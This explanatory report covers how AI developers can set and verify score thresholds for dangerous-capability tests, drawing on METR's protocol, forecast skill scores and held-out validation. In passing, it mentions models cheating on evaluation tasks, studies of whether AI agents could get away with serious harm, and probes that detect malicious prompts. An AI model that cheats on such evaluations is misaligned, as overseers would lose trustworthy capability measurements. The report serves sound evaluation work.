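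METR had not yet run a full evaluation with this method or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as expected. It labelled the collection version 0.1 and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It also warned that evaluators could overestimate a model by treating too many failures as spurious, or underestimate it by missing weaknesses that are easy to fix.

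### What METR does now

METR's current practice, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, keeps the main features of that design. METR first elicits a model's abilities on a small developmental set, where it chooses a harness and fixes spurious failures. It then makes six independent runs at each task in a separate, larger test set, or about 1,000 runs in all. The harness can differ between models and may be general-purpose or a company's own product, such as Claude Code or Codex.

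Much of the later work is looking for cheating. Software and people flag suspicious runs, several reviewers examine them, and METR rescores runs where necessary. METR also checks whether the model had a large enough budget. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment breaks down and some tasks need fixing.

METR has replaced the sum of levels with a curve that relates a model's chance of success to task length, and it reads the time horizon off the curve. It reports that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a developer that wanted a higher threshold would need harder tasks before it could verify that threshold.

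Outside review also has limits. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it, but cautions the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's newer recommendations, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, rely less on test scores alone. Evaluators also study a developer's internal incidents, whether its AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research.

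### Other published procedures

METR's protocol is unusually specific about what evaluators may repair during the final test. Other guidance says more about designing experiments and keeping records.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist that the institute's teams use. Researchers first set a baseline for comparison, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also guard against leakage and report attempts that failed to improve performance. Without the failed attempts, a reader can't tell whether the winning prompt was the first one tried or the fiftieth. The institute says that good elicitation can improve a model as much as multiplying its training computation by five to twenty. A threshold chosen on poorly elicited models would be too low for well elicited ones and would produce many false alarms. The opposite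 mistake is more dangerous, because a threshold chosen on well elicited models will miss dangerous models that later evaluators elicit badly.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, published shared advice for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends splitting the tasks three ways: two to five for informal exploration, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. Evaluators should not look at the final tasks while tuning. The network considers reporting results from the tuning tasks one of the most common and serious mistakes.

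With 200 tasks, that might mean 3 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 47 for the final result. Even if the 47 tasks were independent, a model with a true success rate of 60% could easily score anywhere from 46% to 74% on them, which is a wide range for a decision that depends on one cut-off. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a developer whose threshold triggers expensive safeguards has good reason to keep more tasks for the final result.

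The network's advice builds on NIST AI 800-2, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, including three aims for test design: to allow fair comparisons, resemble real use and control costs. The first two can conflict. Using the same prompt for every model makes the conditions equal, but the prompt may suit some models badly and hide what they can do. The network resolves this by keeping the scoring the same for all models while letting prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do.

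For a score threshold, a developer can fix the method of choosing a harness instead of the harness itself. It might commit to trying three harnesses on the developmental tasks and using the best one in the final test. It must do the same for every model, including those it used to choose the threshold.

The network's advice is mainly about simpler tests that are marked automatically, such as multiple-choice questions. Much of it also applies to tests where models use tools over many steps, but for problems specific to those tests, the network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and METR's protocol, among others. The advice doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

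None of this stops evaluators from changing their plan after seeing the results and then forgetting, or choosing not to mention, that they did. Medical researchers address this problem by pre-registering their studies, which means putting a dated copy of the plan in a public repository before collecting data. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts pre-registration to AI evaluations. Evaluators define their goals, design the test, and write and register a project plan before collecting data. They then analyse the data and publish a report that explains any departures from the plan. The registration can stay private, which would suit a developer that doesn't want to publish details of a biological weapons test.

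The protocol is new. Five of its six worked examples apply it retrospectively to published studies and the sixth is hypothetical, so they don't show how well it works when adopted before a real test. Carro and colleagues concede that it takes more work than reporting results afterwards and is poorly suited to evaluations on very short timelines, which may rule out some of the testing developers do just before a release. They also don't cover how to use a result to decide whether to release a model.

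They allow any departure from the plan if the evaluators can explain it clearly. That works for research, where readers can give less weight to an unplanned analysis, but an explanation can't make a score threshold valid if the developer changed it after seeing the verification results.

### What to fix in advance

A developer should write down the following before it runs the verification set, and leave a dated copy with someone outside the team:

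- Model version. This includes the exact version of the model, whether its safeguards are on and which company's servers run it, because different providers can run the same model with noticeably different abilities. The reference judgement should concern the same version.
- Tools. The developer records the harness, the prompts and any internet access, or the rule for choosing them on the developmental tasks.
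- Compute budget. This covers the limits on text and time for each task and the setting for reasoning effort.
- Number of runs. The developer also says how it will combine them, because a model can score much higher if one success is enough than if the developer averages its runs.
- Scoring. The plan includes the marking rules, the treatment of cheating and the formula that turns results on many tasks into one score.
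- Exclusions. The developer says which runs it will discard, which failures it will repair, and how much cheating or breakage would make the whole result unusable. The last of these would have helped with GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Score threshold. This is the exact score chosen on the developmental set.
- Baseline rule. The developer also records how heavily it weighs a miss against a false alarm.

Some later events don't affect the verification result. If a server crashes and the plan says to rerun interrupted attempts, the developer can rerun them. A new model doesn't require fresh verification either, because the threshold exists to classify new models. It still needs its own test, as does an old model after further training. But if the new model behaves in a way the procedure can't handle, such as cheating on most of the long tasks, its score may not be comparable to earlier scores.

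Evaluators need to repeat verification after changes that could shift the scores, such as a new harness, a larger budget, different tasks or a new way of marking. Even routine updates can shift scores. When METR (2026) expanded its task collection and moved to new testing software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The new estimates mostly stayed within the old margins of error, but shifts of that size could easily move a model across a threshold.

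A developer can check whether a change matters by running its developmental cases under both the old and new procedures. If the scores barely change and every model stays on the same side of the threshold, the developer has some reason to keep the old verification result. However, the comparison may be incomplete because older models may no longer be publicly available. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly for this reason.

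Corrections of honest mistakes are harder to judge. In March 2026, METR fixed an error in its curve-fitting that had made all its curves slightly too shallow (METR, 2026). A developer that finds such an error should recalculate the scores on the developmental set and use the same rule to choose the threshold again. If neither the threshold nor any classification changes, the verification result stands. If the threshold changes, it is safer to verify it on new cases, even though the correction was mechanical, because people look harder for mistakes when they dislike a result.

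A fixed procedure can also become outdated. If better harnesses become widely available, attackers can get better performance from a model than the test does, and a model that scored safely below the threshold may now be dangerous. The developer then has to update the procedure, choose the threshold again and verify it on new cases.

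## Measuring skill against a baseline on the verification set

After freezing the test procedure, the developer runs it on the verification set and counts the errors. The counts are hard to interpret alone, because a rule that needs no test might make just as few. A skill score compares the threshold with such a rule:

skill = (score − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score)

Here "score" means how well the threshold classifies models, such as the share it classifies correctly, not a model's test result. A skill of 1 is perfect, a skill of 0 means the threshold does only as well as the baseline rule, and a negative skill means it does worse. The formula also works for scores where lower is better and a perfect score is 0.

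Suppose the developer applies its 50% threshold, which had the lowest cost on the 40 developmental cases, to 30 new cases. These numbers are also invented. The reference judgements find that 10 of the models have the capability:

| | Has the capability | Lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 50% or more | 8 hits | 7 false alarms |
| Scored below 50% | 2 misses | 13 correct negatives |

The threshold classifies 21 of the 30 models correctly, or 70%. Never raising an alarm would classify 20 correctly, because 20 of the models lack the capability. The threshold's skill over "never alarm" is therefore (21 − 20) / (30 − 20), or 0.10.

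### Two meanings of "baseline"

AI evaluators also use "baseline" to mean human performance, such as that of experts attempting the same tasks as the model or novices working without AI. For example, if novices complete 20% of a laboratory exercise alone and 35% with a model's help, the model added 15 percentage points over the no-AI baseline.

A human baseline doesn't show whether a score threshold sorts models correctly. A model could outperform experts on every task in a test whose threshold has no skill. To measure the threshold's skill, the developer needs a rule that classifies the same 30 models, so that it can compare the rule's errors with the threshold's. Human baselines are useful earlier, when the developer chooses the score threshold or designs the reference judgement.

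### The Peirce, Heidke and Brier skill scores

The World Meteorological Organization's guide *Forecast Verification for the African Severe Weather Forecasting Demonstration Projects* (2014) defines skill as a forecast's accuracy compared with that of a standard forecast, usually one that is simple to produce. Forecasters can calculate skill in several ways, each of which gives higher scores for different things.

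The Youden index, which forecasters call the Peirce skill score, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the example it is 8/10 − 7/20, or 0.45. The score is higher when the threshold better separates capable models from the others. It is zero for any rule that ignores the test, such as "always alarm", where both rates are 100%, or "never alarm", where both are 0%.

The Heidke skill score compares the number of correct classifications with the number expected if the same number of models were flagged at random. The threshold flagged half of the 30 models. Flagging half at random would, on average, correctly classify 5 of the 10 capable models and 10 of the 20 others, for a total of 15. The threshold classified 21 correctly, so its Heidke skill score is (21 − 15) / (30 − 15), or 0.40. The score gives misses and false alarms equal weight.

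If the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, the share of capable models affects Heidke skill but not Peirce skill. With 200 models lacking the capability instead of 20, Heidke skill would fall to 0.11 while Peirce skill would remain 0.45. Both scores are undemanding tests because they compare the threshold with guessing. WMO calls chance "a pretty low standard of accuracy", and the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of weather researchers, says it is usually not the best comparison.

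The Brier skill score applies to predictions given as probabilities. On the developmental set, 15 of the 22 models that scored at least 50% had the capability, as did 1 of the 18 that scored lower. The developer might therefore give new models a 70% chance of having the capability if they score at least 50%, and a 5% chance if they don't. The Brier score is the average squared difference between these probabilities and the outcomes, counting a capable model as 1 and any other as 0. For a capable model, the squared difference is 0.3², or 0.09, if the developer gave it a 70% chance, and 0.95², or about 0.90, if the developer gave it a 5% chance.

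The average Brier score over the 30 cases is 0.200. As a baseline, the developer could give every model a 40% chance of being capable, which was the share of capable models on the developmental set. That baseline scores 0.227, so the Brier skill is 1 − 0.200/0.227, or about 0.12.

The Brier skill score rewards accurate probabilities and heavily penalises confident mistakes. In the example, the two misses account for 30% of the squared error. The score would be more useful if the developer gave finer probabilities, with a higher probability for a model scoring 49% than for a model scoring 10%. But the Joint Working Group warns that the score is unstable on small data sets and that rarer events require larger samples.

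Whether a forecast shows skill can depend on the measure. Finley's tornado forecasts, with 23 misses and 72 false alarms, have an accuracy skill score of −0.86 relative to always forecasting "no tornado", but a Heidke skill score of 0.36 and a Peirce skill score of 0.52. The WMO advises using at least two complementary scores, because a forecast can improve on one score while getting worse in ways that score doesn't measure.

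### Why the threshold lost to "always alarm"

None of these scores reflects how harmful the developer considers each type of error. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) object for this reason to choosing a cut-off with the Youden index, which gives equal weight to catching sick patients and clearing healthy ones, because the two are almost never equally important in medicine. They also say that researchers can't recommend a medical model for use on good statistical scores alone, but need a measure that includes the harm from each type of error and a comparison with the default decision, which is what a doctor would do without any prediction.

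The AI developer's default might be to protect every model, which is the same as "always alarm". The developer had decided that one miss counts as much as ten false alarms, so the threshold's 2 misses and 7 false alarms on the verification set give a weighted error of 2 × 10 + 7, or 27. "Always alarm" produces 20 false alarms and no misses, so its weighted error is 20. The skill of the threshold is (27 − 20) / (0 − 20), or −0.35.

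On the developmental set, the threshold had cost 17 and "always alarm" 24, for a skill of 0.29. The other measures also fell on the new cases, but they stayed positive:

| Measure | Baseline rule | Developmental set | Verification set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce skill | Any rule that ignores the test | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Heidke skill | Random alarms, equally often | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Brier skill | 40% chance for every model | 0.40 | 0.12 |
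| Accuracy skill | Never alarm | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Cost skill | Always alarm | 0.29 | −0.35 |

The threshold and "always alarm" differ only on models that score below 50%, which the threshold clears. Clearing a harmless model avoids one false alarm, while clearing a capable model counts as heavily as ten false alarms. On the developmental set, the threshold cleared 17 harmless models and one capable one, so it did better than "always alarm" by the equivalent of 7 false alarms. On the verification set, it cleared 13 harmless models and two capable ones, so it did worse by the same amount.

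Of the low-scoring models, 6% had the capability on the developmental set and 13% on the verification set. The latter exceeds the 9% limit that this cost ratio implies.

The reversal came mainly from the miss rate, which rose from 6% to 20%, and not from the smaller share of capable models in the new sample. If the hit and false-alarm rates had stayed the same, the threshold's loss on the new cases would have been about 12 instead of 27, and its skill would have risen to about 0.40. The higher miss rate accounts for more than nine-tenths of the difference in loss. The false-alarm rate rose only from 29% to 35%.

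The Peirce skill is positive and the cost skill is negative because the test separates capable models from others, but not well enough for a developer that considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold would have beaten both "always alarm" and "never alarm" if a miss were between about 0.9 and 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm. On the developmental set, the range was about 0.5 to 17.

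People often disagree about the cost ratio, and reporting this range helps when they do. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which surgeons can use to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from different countries discussed how high that probability should be to justify advanced surgery, and their answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses 5% accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, while a surgeon who uses 40% accepts up to 1.5.

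Forecasters handle the same problem by plotting "relative value", a skill score based on expected expense, for every ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a false alarm. Finley's forecasts beat always forecasting "no tornado" for anyone who thinks a missed tornado is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. An AI developer can publish such a plot, but should still judge the threshold by the ratio it wrote down before verification.

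### Baseline rules that are harder to beat

A weak baseline can make a poor threshold look good. If a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, never raising an alarm gives a loss of 100 on the verification set. The threshold's loss is 27, so its skill relative to that rule is 0.73. A developer that reported only this figure would hide that protecting every model gives a lower loss than using the test. The developer should name several simple rules in advance and require the threshold to beat the one with the lowest loss.

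One possible baseline, which forecasters call persistence, gives each new model the same classification as the previous one. Suppose a developer releases ten models in a row, of which the first six lack the capability and the last four have it. Persistence is wrong only about the seventh model, so it is 90% accurate. A test that caught all four capable models but raised two false alarms would be 80% accurate. But persistence makes its one error when the capability first appears, which is when the developer most needs a warning. If a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, persistence has a weighted error of 10 and the test has 2. Persistence would also have missed Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model in cybersecurity.

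Persistence also requires the developer to have a reliable classification of the previous model. If that classification is wrong, the rule can repeat the mistake indefinitely.

Another simple rule is to raise an alarm for every model whose training used more than a certain amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that nobody has verified the rule's assumption that this limit meaningfully separates high-risk systems from lower-risk ones. A developer could test that assumption for one capability by applying the limit to its verification cases.

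A compute limit has practical advantages. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), developers can estimate training compute before they build a model, and outsiders such as data-centre operators may be able to verify it. If a limit had flagged all ten capable models in the example and 15 of the other 20, its total penalty would have been 15, lower than that of either "always alarm" or the 50% threshold. The developer would not have had to run any tasks.

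But a fixed limit becomes less useful as models grow. Training compute for the leading systems has doubled about every six months, so a developer whose newest model has just reached the limit could train one at four times the limit a year later. Once all its new models exceed the limit, the rule gives the same results as "always alarm". The California report also warns that more efficient algorithms can make a limit outdated, and that developers are shifting computation from training to inference, the stage when people use the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the training-compute regimes it compared attaches an obligation to inference. A limit on training compute therefore applies to a model in the same way whether it reasons briefly or at length, although its test score may differ greatly. Both works describe compute limits as a first screen for models that need closer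 attention.

A developer could instead set the limit on a general capability index, which combines results from many ordinary benchmarks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) takes a similar approach to deciding which companies' systems need audits. It covers general-purpose systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, and gives training compute as an example of a proxy that went wrong.

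An index of general capability is an especially useful baseline for a specialised test. If a cybersecurity test predicts the reference judgements no better than the index does, it may just be measuring general ability at greater expense. The test should do better than the index on models trained for a particular field. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that such models might be dangerous in that field despite poor general scores. A verification set with only general-purpose models wouldn't reveal the test's advantage.

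To make the comparison fair, the developer should choose the compute limit or index value on the developmental set and freeze it along with the score threshold. If the developer chooses the limit or value after seeing the verification results, the baseline will look better than it is.

The mix of models in the verification set also affects the skill scores. Suppose the developer adds 20 old, weak models to its 30 verification cases, and all 20 lack the capability and score far below 50%. The threshold's total loss is still 27, but the loss for "always alarm" is now 40, so skill rises from −0.35 to about 0.33. Peirce skill also rises, from 0.45 to 0.63. Yet the test is no better at judging the models whose capability was in doubt. The Joint Working Group warns that combining data from different conditions can make weather forecasts appear more skilful than they are. A developer can avoid this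 effect by verifying the threshold only on models like those it expects to test, or by using a baseline rule that would also clear the weak ones.

### What 30 cases can prove

Only ten of the 30 cases have the capability, too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. With two misses in ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. If the number of false alarms stayed at seven, miss rates in that range would give a total loss of about 10 to 63 on a set like this one. Skill over "always alarm" could therefore be as high as about 0.5 or below −2.

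The reversal could be bad luck. If one of the two missed models had scored slightly higher and crossed the threshold, the cost would have been 17 and skill would have been 0.15. Even if the true miss rate were still one in sixteen, as on the developmental set, ten capable models would produce two or more misses about one time in eight. But the developer chose the threshold partly because it missed so few models on the developmental set, so the true miss rate is probably higher than one in sixteen.

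Showing that a threshold rarely misses capable models takes far more evidence. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%. If the rate were exactly 10%, the chance of catching all of *n* independent capable models would be 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 29. The developer therefore needs to test 29 capable models without a miss. With one miss, the developer needs 46 models in total, and with two misses, 61. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 models without a miss.

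If a third of the models have the capability, the developer would have to assess about 87 models to find 29 that have it, and more if some were versions of the same model.

A rate of 10% is a reasonable target in the example. With a false-alarm rate of 35% and twice as many harmless models as capable ones, the threshold beats "always alarm" only if it misses fewer than 13% of the capable models.

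Adding harmless models doesn't make the estimated miss rate more certain. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (Minus, Coley and colleagues, 2025) studied this with simulations based on the records of about three million patients, predicting self-harm within 90 days of a mental health visit. The reliability of the estimated hit rate depended on the number of events, while the reliability of the estimated share of correctly cleared patients depended on the number of non-events. Accuracy changed with how common the event was, even in large samples.

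Their data also show that accuracy can be misleading. When one model flagged the 1% of patients with the highest predicted risk, its accuracy was about 98.8%, but it caught only 19% of the self-harm events. Predicting that no patient would self-harm would have been about 99.1% accurate. When the model flagged the top 10%, it caught 65% of the events, but its accuracy fell to 87%.

The WMO suggests about 100 cases for meaningful scores but acknowledges that severe weather is often too rare to provide many events. Medical researchers sometimes have much larger samples. For the ovarian tumour model, they had 894 new patients, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. AI developers are unlikely to have a comparable sample for a dangerous capability, so they should publish confidence intervals with their skill scores.

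### A fixed cut-off on new patients

*Using real-world data to dynamically predict flares during tapering of biological DMARDs* (2022) presents a model for patients with rheumatoid arthritis who are gradually reducing their drug dose. The model estimates the chance that a patient's disease will flare up within three months. Using records from two clinics, the researchers chose a cut-off of 14.3% because it had the highest Youden index. They then applied the same cut-off to patients from a clinical trial at other clinics.

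| | Original patients, cut-off 14.3% | New patients, cut-off 14.3% | New patients, cut-off re-chosen at 31.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of flares predicted) | 86.1% | 73.2% | 58.8% |
| Specificity (share of non-flares cleared) | 66.5% | 52.0% | 68.7% |
| Peirce skill | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The results for the original patients come from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly fit a model to part of the data and test it on the rest. This protects against overfitting the model, but the researchers also chose the cut-off on the same data, so the results may be slightly too good. On the new patients, Peirce skill fell by about half, and sensitivity had a 95% confidence interval of 64.4% to 82.0%.

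Choosing a new cut-off recovered very little of that skill. The main problem was that the model was worse at telling which of the new patients would have a flare, and no cut-off could fix that. The 31.5% cut-off is also the best one for the new patients in hindsight, so it would need its own verification. The researchers then simulated treatment decisions in the same trial, favoured a cut-off of 35%, and began a separate trial to test the approach.

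Part of the fall may be due to differences between the two groups of patients, including their age, disease activity and drug dose. The clinical trial also measured flares against each patient's condition at the start, while the clinic records compared each visit with the previous one, so the reference judgement differed too. One of the model's inputs was missing from the trial data, and the researchers set it to zero for everyone. The study can't show how much of the fall came from these differences and how much from fitting the original data too closely.

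The figures for the new patients imply that a flare followed only about 14% of the predictions. Always predicting no flare would have been right about 86% of the time, compared with 55% for the model. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, the model could still be useful, because an unexpected flare may be much worse than keeping a patient on a higher dose for longer.

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish internal validation, which uses data from the same population as the development data, from external validation, which uses data from a different place, time or setting. If an AI developer checks its threshold on models from the same company and year as those it used to set the threshold, the check is closer to internal validation. Models released after the developer froze the threshold would be a harder test, since new training methods may change how test scores relate to dangerous capabilities.

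## Held-out tasks that resemble the developmental tasks

Even if a developer keeps every verification task secret, those tasks may closely resemble the ones it used to choose the threshold. Suppose an engineer builds 200 cybersecurity tasks from 20 templates, ten from each. Tasks from the same template have different file names and passwords, but the same attack solves them all. If the developer randomly assigns half the tasks to choosing the threshold and half to verification, there is about a 97% chance that every template will have tasks in both sets. Prompts and tools tuned on one set will then work unusually well on the other, even if nobody has leaked a task and the model has memorised none of them.

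This random split puts no task in both sets, so it follows the advice of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to keep them completely separate. The network also notes that a more diverse set of items reduces the risk that shared quirks will affect the result.

Tasks can resemble each other in less obvious ways than sharing a template. A task author may keep hiding flaws in the same part of a program. Tasks from one code repository share its conventions, so tools tuned on one task may suit the others. Tasks that run in the same simulated network share its bugs, so a model that finds a way to cheat in one may be able to cheat in all.

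An AI grader can also make the same mistakes on the developmental and held-out tasks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used language models to judge other models' answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer too. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or with the same architecture. If a developer uses the same judge for both sets of tasks, the inflated scores will match and verification won't reveal the error.

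If the verification tasks resemble the developmental tasks, the threshold performs better in the check than it will later, and adding more tasks from the same families doesn't help. The error bars are also too narrow if the verification tasks resemble one another, because similar tasks provide less information than the same number of independent ones. A developer can have either problem without the other. For example, if it moves ten of the 20 families entirely into the verification set, the two sets no longer overlap, but the 100 verification tasks are still ten versions each of ten problems.

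### Related models

Models also come in families, which may share training data, a developer or a base model (a trained model that developers adapt into several products). If a score threshold misses a capable model because that model handles one tool badly, it will probably miss other models built on the same base.

Kim and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did models with the same architecture on the larger leaderboard, where architecture data was available.

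On the smaller leaderboard, the models' accuracy mattered more than whether the same company built them. The researchers' regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. Models with dangerous capabilities are likely to be among the most accurate, so a threshold may fail on several of them at once, even if different companies built them.

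Public information doesn't always show which models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A developer can look for such pairs by comparing models' wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this overlap by asking each model every question five times, then dividing the number of answer pairs in which both models made the same mistake by the number in which at least one was wrong.

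Adding more models to a panel may provide little new evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

These figures describe wrong answers to exam questions, so a developer would still have to estimate how strongly the threshold's errors correlate across related models from its own cases.

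### The design effect

The loss of information depends on the size of the families and how closely results within a family are correlated. Suppose a verification set has k families of m tasks, or n = km tasks in all. Each task's score has variance σ², and scores have correlation ρ within a family and zero correlation between families.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. A family has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρσ². The variance of its total score is therefore

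mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Adding up the k families and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average score:

variance of the average = (σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the tasks were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is called the design effect in survey statistics. The effective sample size is n divided by it.

The engineer's 200 tasks form 20 families of 10, with a correlation of 0.4 between tasks in the same family. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.4, or 4.6, so the 200 tasks carry as much information as about 43 independent ones. If a model solves half of them, the standard error is 7.6 percentage points instead of 3.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 65%, compared with 43% to 57% if the families are ignored. With a score threshold of 60%, a developer who ignored the families would wrongly conclude that the model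 was clearly below it.

It is much better to add families than to add tasks to existing families:

| Families | Tasks in each | Total tasks | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 38 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 43 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 49 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 77 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 143 |

With 20 families, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20/0.4, or 50, however many tasks the developer writes. Debeaupuis is stricter with hospital data and counts only patients, not the cells each one provides.

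The same formula applies to models, where ρ is now the correlation between the threshold's errors on related models. If 30 cases come from 10 families of three models each and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5, or 2, and the 30 cases count as 15 independent ones. They would count as 21 if ρ were 0.2 and about 12 if it were 0.8. A developer with so few cases can't estimate ρ well, so it should report results for a range of values.

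Related models also make it harder to show that a threshold rarely misses capable models. With a design effect of 2, showing a miss rate below 10% takes roughly 58 capable models instead of 29.

### Experiments with random and grouped splits

Researchers have measured how much easier a random split is by testing the same method on both a random split and one that holds out whole groups. Much of the recent work concerns probes, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. Anyone who uses a probe to make decisions has to choose a cut-off and check it on new data, as they would with a test of dangerous capabilities.

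In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin first split the prompts at random, then held out one whole dataset at a time. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a similar comparison with 29 datasets.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses ratings of the knowledge and skills each question requires to predict whether language models will answer it correctly. It holds out individual questions, then whole tasks, then whole benchmarks. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses probes to find out what a model has inferred about the hidden process behind a sequence.

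The first three rows of the table give AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last row gives R², the share of variation that the probe explains.

| Work | Random split | Whole groups held out |
|---|---|---|
| Fomin, four language models | 0.996 to 0.999 | 0.829 to 0.920 |
| *Latent Undertow* | 0.998 | 0.918 |
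| *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* | 0.84 | 0.81 for new tasks, 0.75 for new benchmarks |
| *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* | 0.986 | 0.976 |

Fomin's results are the most relevant to score thresholds because they include error rates. On a dataset of only harmless company emails, the probe wrongly flagged 0.8% when its training data included other emails from that dataset, and 17.4% when it didn't. On a dataset of attempts to extract a password, the miss rate rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. The two rates for each dataset come from different samples of prompts, so the comparison isn't exact. The best cut-off also varied widely depending on which dataset Fomin held out.

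Six of the datasets came with official test sets of prompts the probe had never seen, and its AUC on them was 0.997. However, these prompts came from the same sources as the training data, and a separate classifier could identify a prompt's source from the model's internal activity 89% of the time. Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could classify those prompts correctly just by detecting their source. Even on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, random splits overstated performance by 12.5 percentage points.

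A score meant to measure skill can also reflect where the data came from. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes that estimate how well people write in a foreign language. Exams often set different topics for different levels, so a probe could predict a writer's level from the topic. Similarly, if one author wrote most of the hard developmental tasks, a threshold based on them might partly measure how well models handle that author's style.

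Random splits can also hide how uncertain a result is. In *Latent Undertow*, accuracy had a standard deviation of about one percentage point across random splits, but 25 to 30 points across held-out datasets. Accuracy depended far more on the dataset than on the probe.

Grouped splits don't always make a large difference. The median fall in the last row of the table is 0.010, across 240 combinations of model and process. In one combination, however, R² fell from 0.88 to 0.74 when the researchers tested on a different sequence. A developer can't tell in advance which kind of case it has, but it can find out with little effort by trying both splits on the developmental set.

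Researchers sometimes discover the problem only after publishing. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier paper and earlier versions of the same work had inflated results, partly because each question produced several rows of data and a random split put rows from the same question on both sides. The author now keeps each question's rows on one side, and the code checks this.

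### Splitting by family, author, date or developer

The most direct remedy is to put each task family entirely in either the developmental set or the held-out set. This is harder when relationships overlap. If task A shares an author with task B, and task B shares a repository with task C, all three belong in the same set. A developer can link every pair of related tasks and keep each connected group in one set.

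The links may join so many tasks that no useful split remains. For one analysis, *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) rules out in advance any performance estimate if the largest connected group holds more than 20% of the records or if there are fewer than 25 groups. Those limits suited that study's design, but a developer could adopt a similar rule before looking at any scores.

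Splitting by family also shows how small the verification set effectively is. If the developer holds out six of its 20 families, the 60 verification tasks have an effective sample size of about 13. At a 50% success rate, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. A random split of the same size would look more precise, but only because the developmental set would contain tasks from the same families.

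If one team wrote all the task families, the developer should commission the verification tasks from different people working in a different environment. Fomin warns that holding out whole datasets understates the fall in performance when the datasets share a methodology. When METR measured how much its own elicitation had improved its AI agents, it used a "grab bag" of new tasks instead of its main collection, which had influenced its earlier tuning. METR still suspected that it had chosen a range of difficulty that suited the best agents of the time, which would exaggerate the improvement.

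A developer can also split by date, choosing the threshold on older models and verifying it on newer ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) applies a strict version of this split to BenchPress, a system that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores. For each of 27 models, BenchPress used only data from models released earlier and a few of the new model's own scores. With one of those scores, its typical error was 9.2 percentage points, which could easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. The error fell to 4.8 points with five scores and 2.6 with ten. Adding these scores improved the predictions more than adding data from more older models did.

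A task or model isn't independent of the developmental set just because it is newer. A task written last week from an old template still belongs to that template's family, and a new model may be a lightly modified version of one in the developmental set. When the developer splits by date, it should therefore keep each family on one side of the split.

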